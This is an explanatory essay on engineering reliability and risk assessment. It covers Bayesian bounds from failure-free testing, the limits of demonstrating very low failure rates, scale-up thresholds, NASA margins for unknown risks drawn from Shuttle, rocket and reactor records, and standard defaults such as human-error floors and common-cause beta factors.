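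These points are close together, so mixing up the two priors would do little damage here. After only 100 failure-free demands it would be serious, because the worst prior for the average failure probability then has its second point near 1 in 100. Someone who used that prior to find confidence in the 1 in 1,000 bound would get 96.2%, when the correct worst case is 90.8%. If the acceptance rule required 95%, the system would pass after 100 tests when it should have needed 830. Using the worst prior for the bound to estimate the chance of failure on the next demand would give about 1 in 5,500, when the correct worst case is about 1 in 2,000.

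The question about future demands is often the most practical, because an operator about to run a system for a year wants to know whether it will get through the year. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that a program will handle a given number of future demands without failing. Its formula gives the 88.1% in the table. For the same assessor, after the same 1,000 clean demands, it gives 98.6% for the next 100 demands but only 34.1% for the next 10,000. A clean record can therefore support predictions much better over periods shorter than the record than over longer ones.

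Salako and Muhammad also measured how much it can matter to leave a prior partly unspecified. With Laplace's prior, a program must handle 4,602 demands without failure to show a 99% chance of handling the next 46. They then kept only the weight that this prior puts on failure probabilities below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior with the same three weights requires 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many. The difference comes entirely from the shape of Laplace's prior within the three ranges, which an assessor may have chosen for convenience.

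When a program fails during testing and engineers repair it, keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than treating the repaired program as new and restarting the count. Salako and Muhammad cite this result from earlier work by Littlewood and Wright. Under Laplace's prior, the more cautious approach raises the requirement from 4,602 demands to 9,229 after one failure.

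### Very low failure rates are out of reach

Stricter claims need longer records. By the 3/*n* rule, a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean trials and a bound of 1 in a million takes 3 million. Some safety requirements are far stricter still, such as the common one that critical equipment on civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider this reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Even at that rate, a single critical system would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

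Testing cannot demonstrate that a system meets a very strict reliability requirement, even if it does. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, which gives an average time to failure of 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this, a single copy would have to run without failure for three times the average wait, or about 3.4 million years.

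A program fails less often as engineers find and repair its faults, so they could instead use "reliability growth" models to extrapolate that trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. One of them had failed on 98% of inputs at the start of the series and on less than 0.1% five repairs later. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the one in a billion target, and the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

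Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one helps less. For a command and control system under test, they estimated that the average time to the next failure rose from 289 units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th. Total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units over the same period, so making the system nearly four times as reliable took almost twelve times as much testing. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much damage this can do.

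An exception is a system that receives one input a day and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input. Butler and Finelli calculate that such a system would need only about 1.3 years of testing. But flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so faster testing helps much less there.

Cheaper computing has since made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but argue that even a billion simulated demands are useful only if the simulation is faithful and the program that checks the results can recognise a failure. They also reject the fixed limits others have attributed to them, such as the claim that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

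### When clean tests repeat each other

Every calculation so far assumes the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens when the assessor isn't sure of that. Their model uses one number for how often the system fails and a second for how likely one failure is to follow another.

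At the extreme, the outcome of the first test determines all the rest. A system of this kind with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of passing the first test, and if it does, it will pass every later one too. Passing 3,000 tests is then no better evidence than passing one.

Salako and Zhao considered an assessor who allows a 5% chance that test results are positively linked. As clean tests build up, this assessor's worst-case confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000 at first rises almost as fast as it would with independent tests, then peaks and falls back towards zero. It falls because even a good system should eventually fail in a very long series of independent tests, so a long enough clean record becomes evidence that the tests are linked. The tests might all be too easy, for instance, or the checking program might be missing failures. The worst case is then that the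 tests are linked and the system is poor.

This result depends on how pessimistic the assessor's other beliefs are. If the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults, preliminary results suggest that doubts about independence matter much less. But in any long series of similar tests, the assessor eventually learns less from another repetition than from checking whether the tests could have revealed the failure.

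### Why a threshold breaks the calculation

A discontinuous failure links tests in much the same way. If all the trials took place below the threshold, they all passed for the same reason, and none sampled the conditions above it.

In the Canadian room fires, for example, 31 kg of wood did not cause flashover, but 52 kg with the same opening did. Suppose somebody had burned 31 kg of wood in that room 3,000 times without a flashover. The 3/*n* rule would correctly give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of flashover with 31 kg, but that bound would be badly wrong for 52 kg.

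There are now two unknown probabilities, one below the threshold and one above it. The chance of the clean record depends only on the first, so applying Bayes' theorem does not change the assessor's belief about the second unless the assessor has reason to think the two are related.

Engineers often have a reason to extrapolate from a successful test to similar conditions. If a steel beam bends slightly under 10 tonnes, it will probably hold 10.1, because beams respond smoothly to load over most of their range. Littlewood and Strigini argue that nobody can assume this continuity for software. A program usually fails because of a particular, unobvious combination of events, not because a measurable stress has become too great, so a test very close to that combination may look normal.

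Zhao and colleagues show how much a failure-free record counts under new conditions, depending on how sure the assessor is that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old. In their example, self-driving cars have covered 69 million miles in one city without a death, which is just enough for 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers there. The company then wants to operate in a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the cars than the first, the cars need no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, the cars need about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80%, they need about 170 million, more than twice the original test. If the assessor is 10% sure or less, the worst-case confidence is zero, however far the cars drive. The same figures apply if the company stays in the first city but installs a new version of the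 software.

A steady trend of improvement cannot safely replace such a belief. Developers of self-driving cars report how often human drivers take over, and this rate has generally fallen. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, the average can fall even if some updates are not improvements. If the latest update has made the cars much more dangerous, a forecast based on the trend will not reflect the change until the next failure.

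### Count scale-ups instead of trials

When the assessor can't defend any particular belief about how the old and new conditions are related, a simpler approach is to count each scale-up as one trial. A scale-up is a move to a larger system, new permissions or new operating conditions, after which earlier test results may not hold. If the concern is that a scale-up might cross an unknown threshold, the relevant record is how many earlier scale-ups did so.

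Suppose the operators of a chemical reactor have raised its working pressure ten times and run 300 batches after each increase, all 3,000 without incident. Laplace's formula gives a 1 in 3,002 chance that the next batch at the present pressure will go wrong. For the chance that the next pressure increase will cause trouble, *n* is 10 and the formula gives 1/12, or about 8%, which is about 250 times higher even though both estimates come from the same operating history.

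The other estimates change in the same way. Jeffreys's formula gives 0.5/11, or about 4.5%, and the 95% upper bound is about 26%. The 3/*n* shortcut would put that bound at 30% because it is accurate only when *p* is small, so for short records the assessor should solve (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 exactly. If the operators plan ten more increases, Laplace's prior gives a 48% chance that at least one will cause trouble.

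Conservative Bayesian inference also applies here. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the chance of trouble per scale-up is at most 1%. After ten uneventful scale-ups, the worst-case confidence that this chance is at most 10% is 95.9%. Most of that confidence comes from the original belief, which ten observations can do little to correct if it is mistaken.

The 300 batches after each increase are still useful for checking whether the increase was safe. If an increase had created a 1% chance of failure per batch, there would be about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 300 batches, but only an 18% chance in 20. An operator who raises the pressure every few days may therefore have a long list of scale-ups but little evidence about whether any of them was safe.

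### When scale-ups are not comparable

The estimate of 1/12 assumes that all the scale-ups, including the next one, are comparable, meaning that before any of them happened the assessor had no reason to expect trouble from one more than from another. Ten uneventful increases provide much less evidence about the next change if they were each 5% and the next is 50%, or if the next change is to a new catalyst rather than a higher pressure.

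The number of successes also depends on what counts as one scale-up. The operators could divide one large pressure increase into ten small ones and claim ten successes without covering a wider range of pressures. The assessor should therefore define a scale-up before looking at the record, for example as a 20% rise in pressure, and use the same definition for the next increase.

Scale-ups are also not comparable if the operators learn from each one and improve the system before the next. The estimate may then be too high, since early steps would have been riskier than later ones, as early flights of new rockets have often been. Selection makes the estimate too low. Suppose 20 companies try the same series of pressure increases, and eight have an explosion and close down. The remaining 12 all have perfect records, and each could calculate a reassuringly low risk from its own record. An assessor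 should look for the eight that closed and include their scale-ups in the count.

Laplace's formula is least suitable when engineers already know that a threshold lies within a certain range. Its risk estimate falls with each success, even though the chance of crossing the threshold on the next step can rise. Suppose an experimenter knows that the room in the Canadian tests flashes over at some weight of wood between 31 and 52 kg, and adds 1 kg per fire. If each of the 21 steps is equally likely to be the one that crosses the threshold, the chance of flashover on the first step is 1 in 21. After ten steps without flashover, only 11 possibilities remain, so the chance on the next step is 1 in 11.

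## Add a margin for causes nobody has identified

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) covers only the scenarios on the analyst's list, whereas a test record reflects every cause of failure present during the tests, including causes nobody had thought of. For a new system with few test runs, the total failure probability from the PRA may be the only figure available, and it is probably too low. An assessor can correct it with a multiplier based on how far similar totals have fallen below actual failure rates in the past.

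Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett worked out such a correction for NASA in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. They divide a system's true risk into known risk, which a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can calculate, and unknown and underappreciated (UU) risk, which it misses. The margin ratio is UU risk divided by known risk. With a ratio of 4, the true risk is five times the calculated figure.

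NASA expected managers to hold reserves of mass, money and time against surprises, but it had no rule for adding a similar margin to the calculated chance of losing a crew. Benjamin and colleagues point out that large space programmes have overrun their early cost estimates by factors of about 3 to 4.6, and they suspect that the habits behind those overruns also lead people to underestimate safety risks. The failure records are better evidence, because this is only an analogy and most of the cost figures come from Wikipedia.

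### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

In 1982, a year after the Shuttle first flew, a contractor used engineering judgement to estimate the chance of losing the crew on one flight at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In 1983, another contractor relied more on failure data and estimated about 1 in 35. NASA's first in-house probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in 1995, covered only part of the vehicle and gave 1 in 131. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, full-scope PRAs gave figures between 1 in 90 and 1 in 61.

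The most recent of these models included the lessons of both fatal accidents. Analysts at NASA's Johnson Space Center later adjusted it to match the Shuttle's design at each earlier launch. For the first flight, it gave a risk of about 1 in 12.

Benjamin and colleagues then asked how much of that risk a good PRA could have found at the time. One of them reviewed the model's main accident scenarios and changed the two that the accidents had exposed, a catastrophic failure of a solid rocket motor and debris strikes during ascent. He replaced their hindsight probabilities with the much lower values that NASA assigned to these scenarios late in the programme. The total for the first flight fell to 1 in 42, so the true risk had been about 3.5 times the known risk. The ratio was about five just before the Challenger accident, on the 25th flight, and about three before the 87th flight.

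The hindsight figure may be somewhat high. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 12, the Shuttle would have had only about a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, as it did. But the 1982 estimate was far too low. Even at 1 in 1,000, the chance of losing a crew within 25 flights would have been about 2.5%. Laplace's formula, which uses only the record of safe flights, would have given 1 in 26 just before the accident.

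### Challenger and Columbia were known hazards

Hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in one of Challenger's rocket boosters and struck the external fuel tank, which ruptured. Foam from Columbia's tank punctured the front edge of a wing during launch, and the orbiter broke up during re-entry when hot plasma entered through the hole. Before either accident, engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers. According to Benjamin and colleagues, earlier successes had made people overconfident, and nobody had properly checked the models of foam damage across the full range of flight conditions.

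Both risks were therefore underappreciated rather than unknown. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) uses "underappreciated" only for risks that people underestimate because they don't understand the cause well enough. The term doesn't cover risks that people underestimate just because nobody has analysed them in detail. More of the same analysis would correct those underestimates, but it might not have helped with the O-rings.

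Most of the risk missing from an estimate can therefore come from a hazard that the assessor listed and assigned a number. Testing parts separately may not reveal the error, because in both accidents one part of the vehicle damaged another. Testing the whole vehicle in flight conditions could reveal it, but such tests cost too much to repeat often enough to demonstrate a low probability.

### Early rocket launches

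The Shuttle is a single programme, so Benjamin and colleagues also looked at 19 families of launch vehicle that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of them had launched at least five times by 1999. Counting only the first five launches of each of these fifteen, 21 of 75 failed (28%). Over all launches by the 19 families, 251 of 3,665 failed (about 7%). Only two of the fifteen, the Shuttle and Ukraine's Zenit, had no failures in their first five launches.

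Early launches therefore failed about four times as often as launches in general, but this factor of 4 is not a margin ratio, because some of the improvement came from reducing risks that engineers already understood. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that known risk typically halves as a system matures. If we divide the 4 by 2 to account for this, the total risk at the start was about twice the known risk, which gives a margin ratio of only 1.

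Programmes vary widely around this average. Benjamin and colleagues estimated early failure rates by counting how many launches it took to accumulate ten failures. The American Atlas took 19, a failure rate of 53%, and they judged its initial total risk to be about three times its known risk. The factor was about ten for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which they treat as one family. It was close to one for Delta, because engineers had built it from an earlier rocket, Thor, and replaced the components that had proved unreliable.

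Reliability growth of this kind also occurs outside rocketry. In data on electrical and aircraft equipment from the 1960s, initial failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rates. For US Army helicopters, missiles, navigation systems and radars, they were up to six times the mature rates. Benjamin and colleagues allow a factor of two for better technology and attribute the remaining factors of about 6 and 3 to UU risk.

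Growth models describe such histories well, but Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems*, call them only weakly predictive of the risk on a particular new system's first flight. The models capture influences that a PRA tends to leave out, such as how an organisation behaves, because they just count successes and failures. Youngblood and Dezfuli use them to forecast "a very real chance" of a failure in a new launch system's first several flights, unless the system is unlike its predecessors.

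### Reactor accidents

The first full-scope PRA was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of operation for a US commercial reactor. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

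Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked adequate instruments to diagnose the problem, and the study's estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling did not include this possibility. At Chernobyl, operators took actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet cover. Without those two accidents, the rate is about 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction. But both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, when the observed rate was ten times the prediction. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the calculated one, so the margin ratio was between 3 and 9.

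Three accidents are a small sample. Even if the prediction of 1 in 20,000 had been right, there would have been about a 4% chance of three or more by the end of 2012. The comparison also applies a prediction for American reactors to reactors worldwide, including a Soviet one of a very different design. However, Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident because it had a single trigger, and counting its three meltdowns separately would raise the observed rate to about 1 in 3,000. The reactor record supports the view that early PRAs missed a good deal of risk, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish a ratio of 3 from a ratio of 6.

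### The margin ratios

Benjamin and colleagues used this evidence to draw up a table for systems that have not yet operated. The ratio depends on time pressure, how managers rank safety against cost and schedule, how freely people can raise concerns, and how novel the design is. In the version below, a "novel design" has significantly new technology, a new combination of existing technology, a scale beyond its designers' experience, or tight coupling, meaning that trouble in one part quickly spreads to others.

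| Margin ratio | Total risk ÷ known risk | Conditions | Programme it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with positive signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Molniya/Soyuz after 125 flights |
| About 1 | 2 | Mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management; no novel design | Delta, first 75 flights |
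| About 2 | 3 | At least moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management; novel design | Atlas, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | 3 | Significant time pressure; novel design; but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, if the improvements made after Columbia had been in place |
| About 4 | 5 | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management; novel design | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
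| Up to 9 | 10 | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical management; new technology, new combinations or scaling well beyond experience | Molniya/Soyuz, first 75 flights |

The Atlas row may be missing a "not". After listing the unfavourable management conditions, the original continues "but with a design philosophy that does involve significantly new technology". The "but" suggests that something favourable should follow. As printed, the row differs from the one for a ratio of 4 only in the degree of time pressure.

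However, NASA (2014) printed the same wording in the second volume of its *System Safety Handbook*, and it fits Atlas, the programme behind the row, which Benjamin and colleagues describe as a system "derived from scratch". Because the wording alone does not settle the matter, an assessor whose system has a novel design, moderate time pressure and no priority for safety should check whether the decision would change if the ratio were 4 instead of 2.

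### Applying a ratio

Suppose a PRA gives a new crewed spacecraft a 1 in 500 chance of losing its crew on each flight. The design is novel, the schedule is tight, and managers rank cost equally with safety, so the assessor chooses a ratio of 4.

- Known risk: 1/500 = 0.002
- UU risk: 4 × 0.002 = 0.008
- Total risk: 0.002 + 0.008 = 0.010, or 1 in 100

Multiplying the known risk by 4 instead of 5 would give 1 in 125. This mistake is easy to make because the same table can be written with either number. NASA's handbook prints both and calls the larger one the "safety performance factor".

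The handbook also works backwards from the highest tolerable risk to a target for designers. If that limit is 1 in 100 on early flights and the factor is 5, the known risk calculated in the PRA must be no more than 1 in 500. A design with a calculated risk of 1 in 100 would, by this reasoning, have a true risk of about 1 in 20.

Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024), in the *NASA Risk Management Handbook*, still recommend allowing for UU risk and cite the same ratios. They warn that a risk figure that includes only identified scenarios is systematically too low. Their illustrative example describes a system under significant time pressure but with safety ahead of cost. The original table gives such a system a total of about three times the known risk, but the example uses five. For a known risk of 1 in 100, a factor of three gives a total of about 1 in 33 and a factor of five gives 1 in 20,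 so the assessor should record which row supplied the factor.

NASA regards the margin as a best estimate of UU risk. According to its handbook, the uncertainty is so large that a high-confidence margin would be difficult to justify. Multiplying by five is therefore not a precautionary default. An assessor who wants one has to add caution separately, for example by using the next row of the table and saying so.

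### How quickly the margin shrinks

Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk of every launch vehicle they examined halved in about 40 flights, as long as UU risk dominated. Their fitted curves start at values from 0.13 to 0.72, but all decline by about 1.8% per flight. They suggest that the rate is similar because every programme had the same policy of changing the design or the operating procedures as soon as it found the cause of a failure.

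In the example, UU risk would fall from 0.008 to 0.004 after 40 flights and 0.002 after 80. If the known risk stayed at 0.002, the total risk would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 167 and then 1 in 250. After 125 flights, about a tenth of the original UU risk would remain, so the ratio of 0 in the table's first row is slightly too low by this rule, though that row also requires evidence that the risk has levelled off.

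More flights justify a smaller margin only if people learn from them and make repairs. Changes to the system can also call for a larger one. According to the hindsight model, the redesign after Challenger cut the Shuttle's total risk by about 40%. Later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, and more debris began hitting the orbiter. The total risk rose by about 80%, at a time when someone counting only flights would have lowered the margin.

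The 40-flight figure probably doesn't apply to systems that rarely fail. Atlas engineers had ten failures to learn from in 19 flights. A spacecraft with a total risk of 1 in 100 per flight has only about a one in three chance of failing in its first 40 flights, so nearly all the learning would have to come from smaller anomalies. Youngblood and Dezfuli therefore recommend investigating every anomaly, including those that do not look like near misses, because many causes of failure first show up in a mild form. They accept that some causes do not, and can be severe enough to cause an accident the first time they occur. A discontinuous failure with no precursor has this kind of cause, so a margin for it should not shrink just because the flights have been uneventful.

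### How far to trust the ratios

Each of the ratios above zero depends mainly on one launch programme. The ratios in the table vary with time pressure, priorities, management style and novelty, but four programmes are too few to separate the effects of these factors. Molniya and Soyuz had the highest ratio and nearly all the worst conditions, so their record can't show whether time pressure or hierarchical management did more harm. The ratio for Delta is also approximate. Benjamin and colleagues found that its initial total risk roughly equalled its known risk, which would make the ratio roughly 0, but the table gives about 1.

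The division between known and UU risk is partly a matter of judgement. Most of the rocket programmes had no PRA, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known part from the failure history. They acknowledge that other methods produce significantly different initial failure rates from the same data, some higher and some lower. For the Shuttle, they had to imagine what a careful PRA would have concluded before the accidents. The hindsight model also includes only causes that had come to light by the end of the programme, so any cause still undiscovered then would make the true ratio higher.

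Choosing programmes because they had accidents pushes the ratios the other way. NASA's handbook recommends studying programmes with a history of catastrophic accidents or near misses because they reveal what earlier analyses overlooked. A programme whose PRA was nearly complete would have had fewer surprises and be less likely to be studied. NASA says its example is meant to illustrate a way of thinking, not to justify particular values.

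Benjamin and colleagues say the ratios apply only if the known risk is consistent with results from similar systems that have long operating experience and full-scope PRAs. They do not apply to a partial analysis that knowingly leaves out important sources of risk. For example, multiplying the Shuttle's 1982 estimate of 1 in 1,000 by five gives 1 in 200, still about 17 times lower than the hindsight figure of 1 in 12. Multiplying the known risk of 1 in 42 by five gives about 1 in 8, which is too high but much closer.

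Using the ratio also means assuming that UU risk rises and falls with known risk. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by pointing out that repairs after an accident often have wider benefits. After Columbia, for example, astronauts began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, which also let them find damage from small meteoroids. But they concede that a narrow repair has no such effect. If engineers halve the known risk in the example, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, by replacing one faulty valve, multiplying by five gives 1 in 200, as if UU risk had halved too. If UU risk is still 0.008, the total is 0.009, or about 1 in 111. An assessor should reduce the margin after a repair only if there is reason to think the repair also helps against causes nobody has found.

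### Starting from the total instead

In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Everett and Dezfuli (2018) work backward from the total probability of failure instead of using the multiplier. They ask experts how likely a system of this type is to fail from any cause, then calculate how much of that probability the PRA does not account for.

Let *P*<sub>T</sub> be the total probability of failure, *P*<sub>K</sub> the part from known causes and *P*<sub>U</sub> the part from unknown causes. The system fails if either kind of cause occurs. If they are independent, the total is the sum of the two probabilities minus the chance that both occur:

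*P*<sub>T</sub> = *P*<sub>K</sub> + *P*<sub>U</sub> − *P*<sub>K</sub>*P*<sub>U</sub>

Solving for the unknown part gives:

*P*<sub>U</sub> = (*P*<sub>T</sub> − *P*<sub>K</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>K</sub>)

In Everett and Dezfuli's example, the PRA gives 0.1 and experts believe the total is 0.3, so the unknown part is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. To reflect uncertainty about both figures, they also ran the calculation with a probability distribution for each and got an average of 0.23. They assumed that whatever makes the known risk higher than expected, such as poor safety management, also makes the unknown risk higher.

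The experts have to base their belief on a comparison group. Everett and Dezfuli observe that failure rates for launch vehicles have historically levelled off at about 1 in 200, so a new design is unlikely to be better than about 1 in 500. Suppose a PRA for a new rocket gives 1 in 2,000 and the assessor believes the total is 1 in 200. The formula then gives about 0.0045 for the unknown part, nine times the known part. This margin ratio follows from the two estimates, so the assessor did not have to choose it.

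Unlike a multiplier, this approach works when *P*<sub>K</sub> is zero because the PRA identified no risk. The formula then gives *P*<sub>U</sub> = *P*<sub>T</sub>, which assigns all the expected risk to unknown causes. The approach also lets the analyst add an "unknown causes" entry for an individual subsystem. A new engine might get a large entry and a fuel pump with a long service record a small one, which would show engineers where to look for hidden faults.

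The formula fails if the PRA total is higher than the experts' figure, since known causes can't account for more than all failures. The two estimates would then rest on conflicting assumptions. Even when they don't conflict, the experts should revise their belief after seeing the PRA. Everett and Dezfuli handle this by estimating what fraction of the total risk the PRA is likely to have found. In their example the fraction averages 0.3, which corresponds to a margin ratio of about 2.3. A ratio of 4 implies that the PRA found only a fifth of the total risk. The Bayesian method therefore still needs a judgement about how complete the PRA is, and the obvious source is the history of similar programmes.

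Everett and Dezfuli do not think it is much of a restriction to require a prior belief about the total risk. They argue that somebody without one would have no grounds even to suspect unknown causes. This is reasonable for rockets, which engineers have launched thousands of times, but less convincing for a system that doesn't closely resemble any other. An engineer may have good reason to suspect that an analysis is missing something without being able to say whether the total risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Then the formula only subtracts the known risk from whatever total the assessor entered.

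### When the whole argument may be wrong

Both methods assume that the known part is roughly right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider what happens if the argument behind a very low estimate is itself mistaken, because of a bad theory, an unsuitable model or a slip in the calculation. If *X* is the disaster and *A* is the event that the argument is sound, then:

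*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

The calculated risk is only *P*(*X* | *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose this is 1 in a billion, that 1 in 1,000 arguments of this kind contains a serious flaw, and that without the argument the assessor would have put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 10 million, which makes the total risk about 100 times the calculated risk.

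The same correction would make no practical difference for the spacecraft with a total risk of 1 in 100. Even if a flawed argument meant a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, the possibility of a flaw would add only 1 in 10,000 to the total. The correction matters when the calculated risk is much smaller than the chance that somebody has made a mistake.

The hardest term to estimate is *P*(*X* | not *A*). A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't show that the system is dangerous, so the assessor has to fall back on whatever they would have believed without the argument, which for a poorly understood failure may itself be a default. But the formula still shows which work would help. Refining the calculation from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion would leave the total at about 1 in 10 million. A second argument for safety, with different assumptions and different people checking it, could lower the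 total much more, because a disaster would then usually require both arguments to be wrong.

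## Use standard default values and limits on claimed reliability

Assessors have to choose a prior belief, a margin ratio and a comparison group themselves, and two careful assessors may choose differently. Regulators and standards committees in several industries reduce this problem by publishing default values in advance. They also set claim limits, which are the lowest failure probabilities anyone may claim for a system, whatever the analysis shows. These differ from tolerable-risk limits, which restrict how much risk people may accept.

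### Human error

Nuclear risk analysts assign probabilities to mistakes such as a technician leaving a valve closed after a test. A plant model can contain too many of these to study one by one, so analysts often start with a screening value, a deliberately high probability. If an accident scenario involving the mistake is negligible even at that value, they drop the scenario. Otherwise they study the mistake in detail and replace the value.

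The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns in its guide to good practice against leaving a screening value in the model instead of replacing it with a detailed estimate. Doing so makes that mistake look like a leading source of risk and other failures look less important than they are. For mistakes made before an accident begins, the NRC expects a detailed assessment to give a probability between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, including the chance that somebody catches the mistake. An independent check against a written list might cut the probability to a tenth. The NRC considers anything below the range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 suspect unless the analyst justifies it. In guidance for the gas industry, IGEM, the professional body for gas engineers, adds that claiming a lower probability of error requires more rigorous management to ensure a competent operator is always available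 and paying attention.

Screening values can also be too optimistic when multiplied together. In the NRC's example, three mistakes in one scenario each have a screening value of 0.01. Multiplying them gives 1 in a million, so the analyst may drop the scenario as negligible. But multiplying assumes that the mistakes are independent, and a technician who misreads the procedure for one valve will probably misread it for the next.

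THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), a long-established method, corrects for this with five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. If the second mistake would have probability *p* on its own, its probability after the first is (1 + 19*p*)/20 for low dependence, (1 + 6*p*)/7 for moderate and (1 + *p*)/2 for high. With *p* = 0.01, these are about 0.06, 0.15 and 0.5. Three highly dependent mistakes then have a joint probability of 0.01 × 0.505 × 0.505, or about 1 in 390, some 2,500 times higher than if they were independent. Choosing a level also sets a minimum probability for the second mistake, which for high dependence is one half, however careful the second person is. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) revises these equations.

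Many analysts also set a minimum for the joint probability of all the human errors in a scenario, in case the errors are linked in a way nobody noticed. A common value is 1 in 100,000. Minimums for human error range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million across methods, and the evidence for them is thin. The guidelines for one American method, SPAR-H, base a minimum of 1 in 100,000 partly on the rate of cardiac death, presumably because an operator who collapses can't act. Other minimums are based on typical hardware failure probabilities.

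### Redundant parts that fail together

Engineers often install two copies of a safety device, such as a pump, so that one can fail without causing an accident. The second pump protects against a worn bearing in the first, but a design error, a faulty maintenance procedure or a flood can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The beta factor, *β*, is the share of one device's failures whose cause also disables the other.

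Suppose each of two channels fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and the system works if either channel does. If *β* is 5%, the calculation has two parts:

- Both channels fail from one cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- Both fail from separate causes: (0.95 × 0.001)<sup>2</sup> = 0.0000009
- Total: 0.0000509, or about 1 in 19,600

Common causes account for 98% of the total probability of failure. The second channel has made the system about 20 times as reliable, but an analyst who ignored common causes would have expected a factor of 1,000.

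| *β* | System's probability of failure on demand | Share from common causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0% |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 91% |
| 5% | 1 in 19,600 | 98% |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 99% |

A third identical channel would hardly improve reliability. The chance of all three failing separately is below one in a billion, but a cause that disables all three still has a probability of 0.00005. The 2026 consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), likewise attributes the limit on reliability to common causes and not to the number of redundant parts.

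Leaving *β* out of the model amounts to setting it to zero. Part 6 of the electronic-safety standard IEC 61508 provides a scoring method for choosing a value instead. The engineer awards points for defences such as physical separation, different technology in each channel and staff training. The total determines *β*, which ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and final devices such as valves. Even with the best score for sensors, a *β* of 1%, the pair in the example is about 11 times more likely to fail than it would be if failures were independent.

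The points depend largely on engineering judgement, though operators can instead use their plant's own records of common-cause failures if it has them. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024) requires operators to justify their choice of *β*, for which ONR prescribes no values.

### The ceiling for ordinary control systems

Process plants have ordinary control systems that keep temperature and pressure in range, and separate safety systems that act when control fails. A designer may want to count the ordinary system as protection, since it often corrects a disturbance before anything dangerous happens. IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, lets the designer assume that it reduces the risk by a factor of at most 10. If a disturbance occurs once a year and would burst a vessel unless the control system responded, the designer must assume no fewer than one uncorrected disturbance every ten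 years, even if the plant's own data suggest one every fifty.

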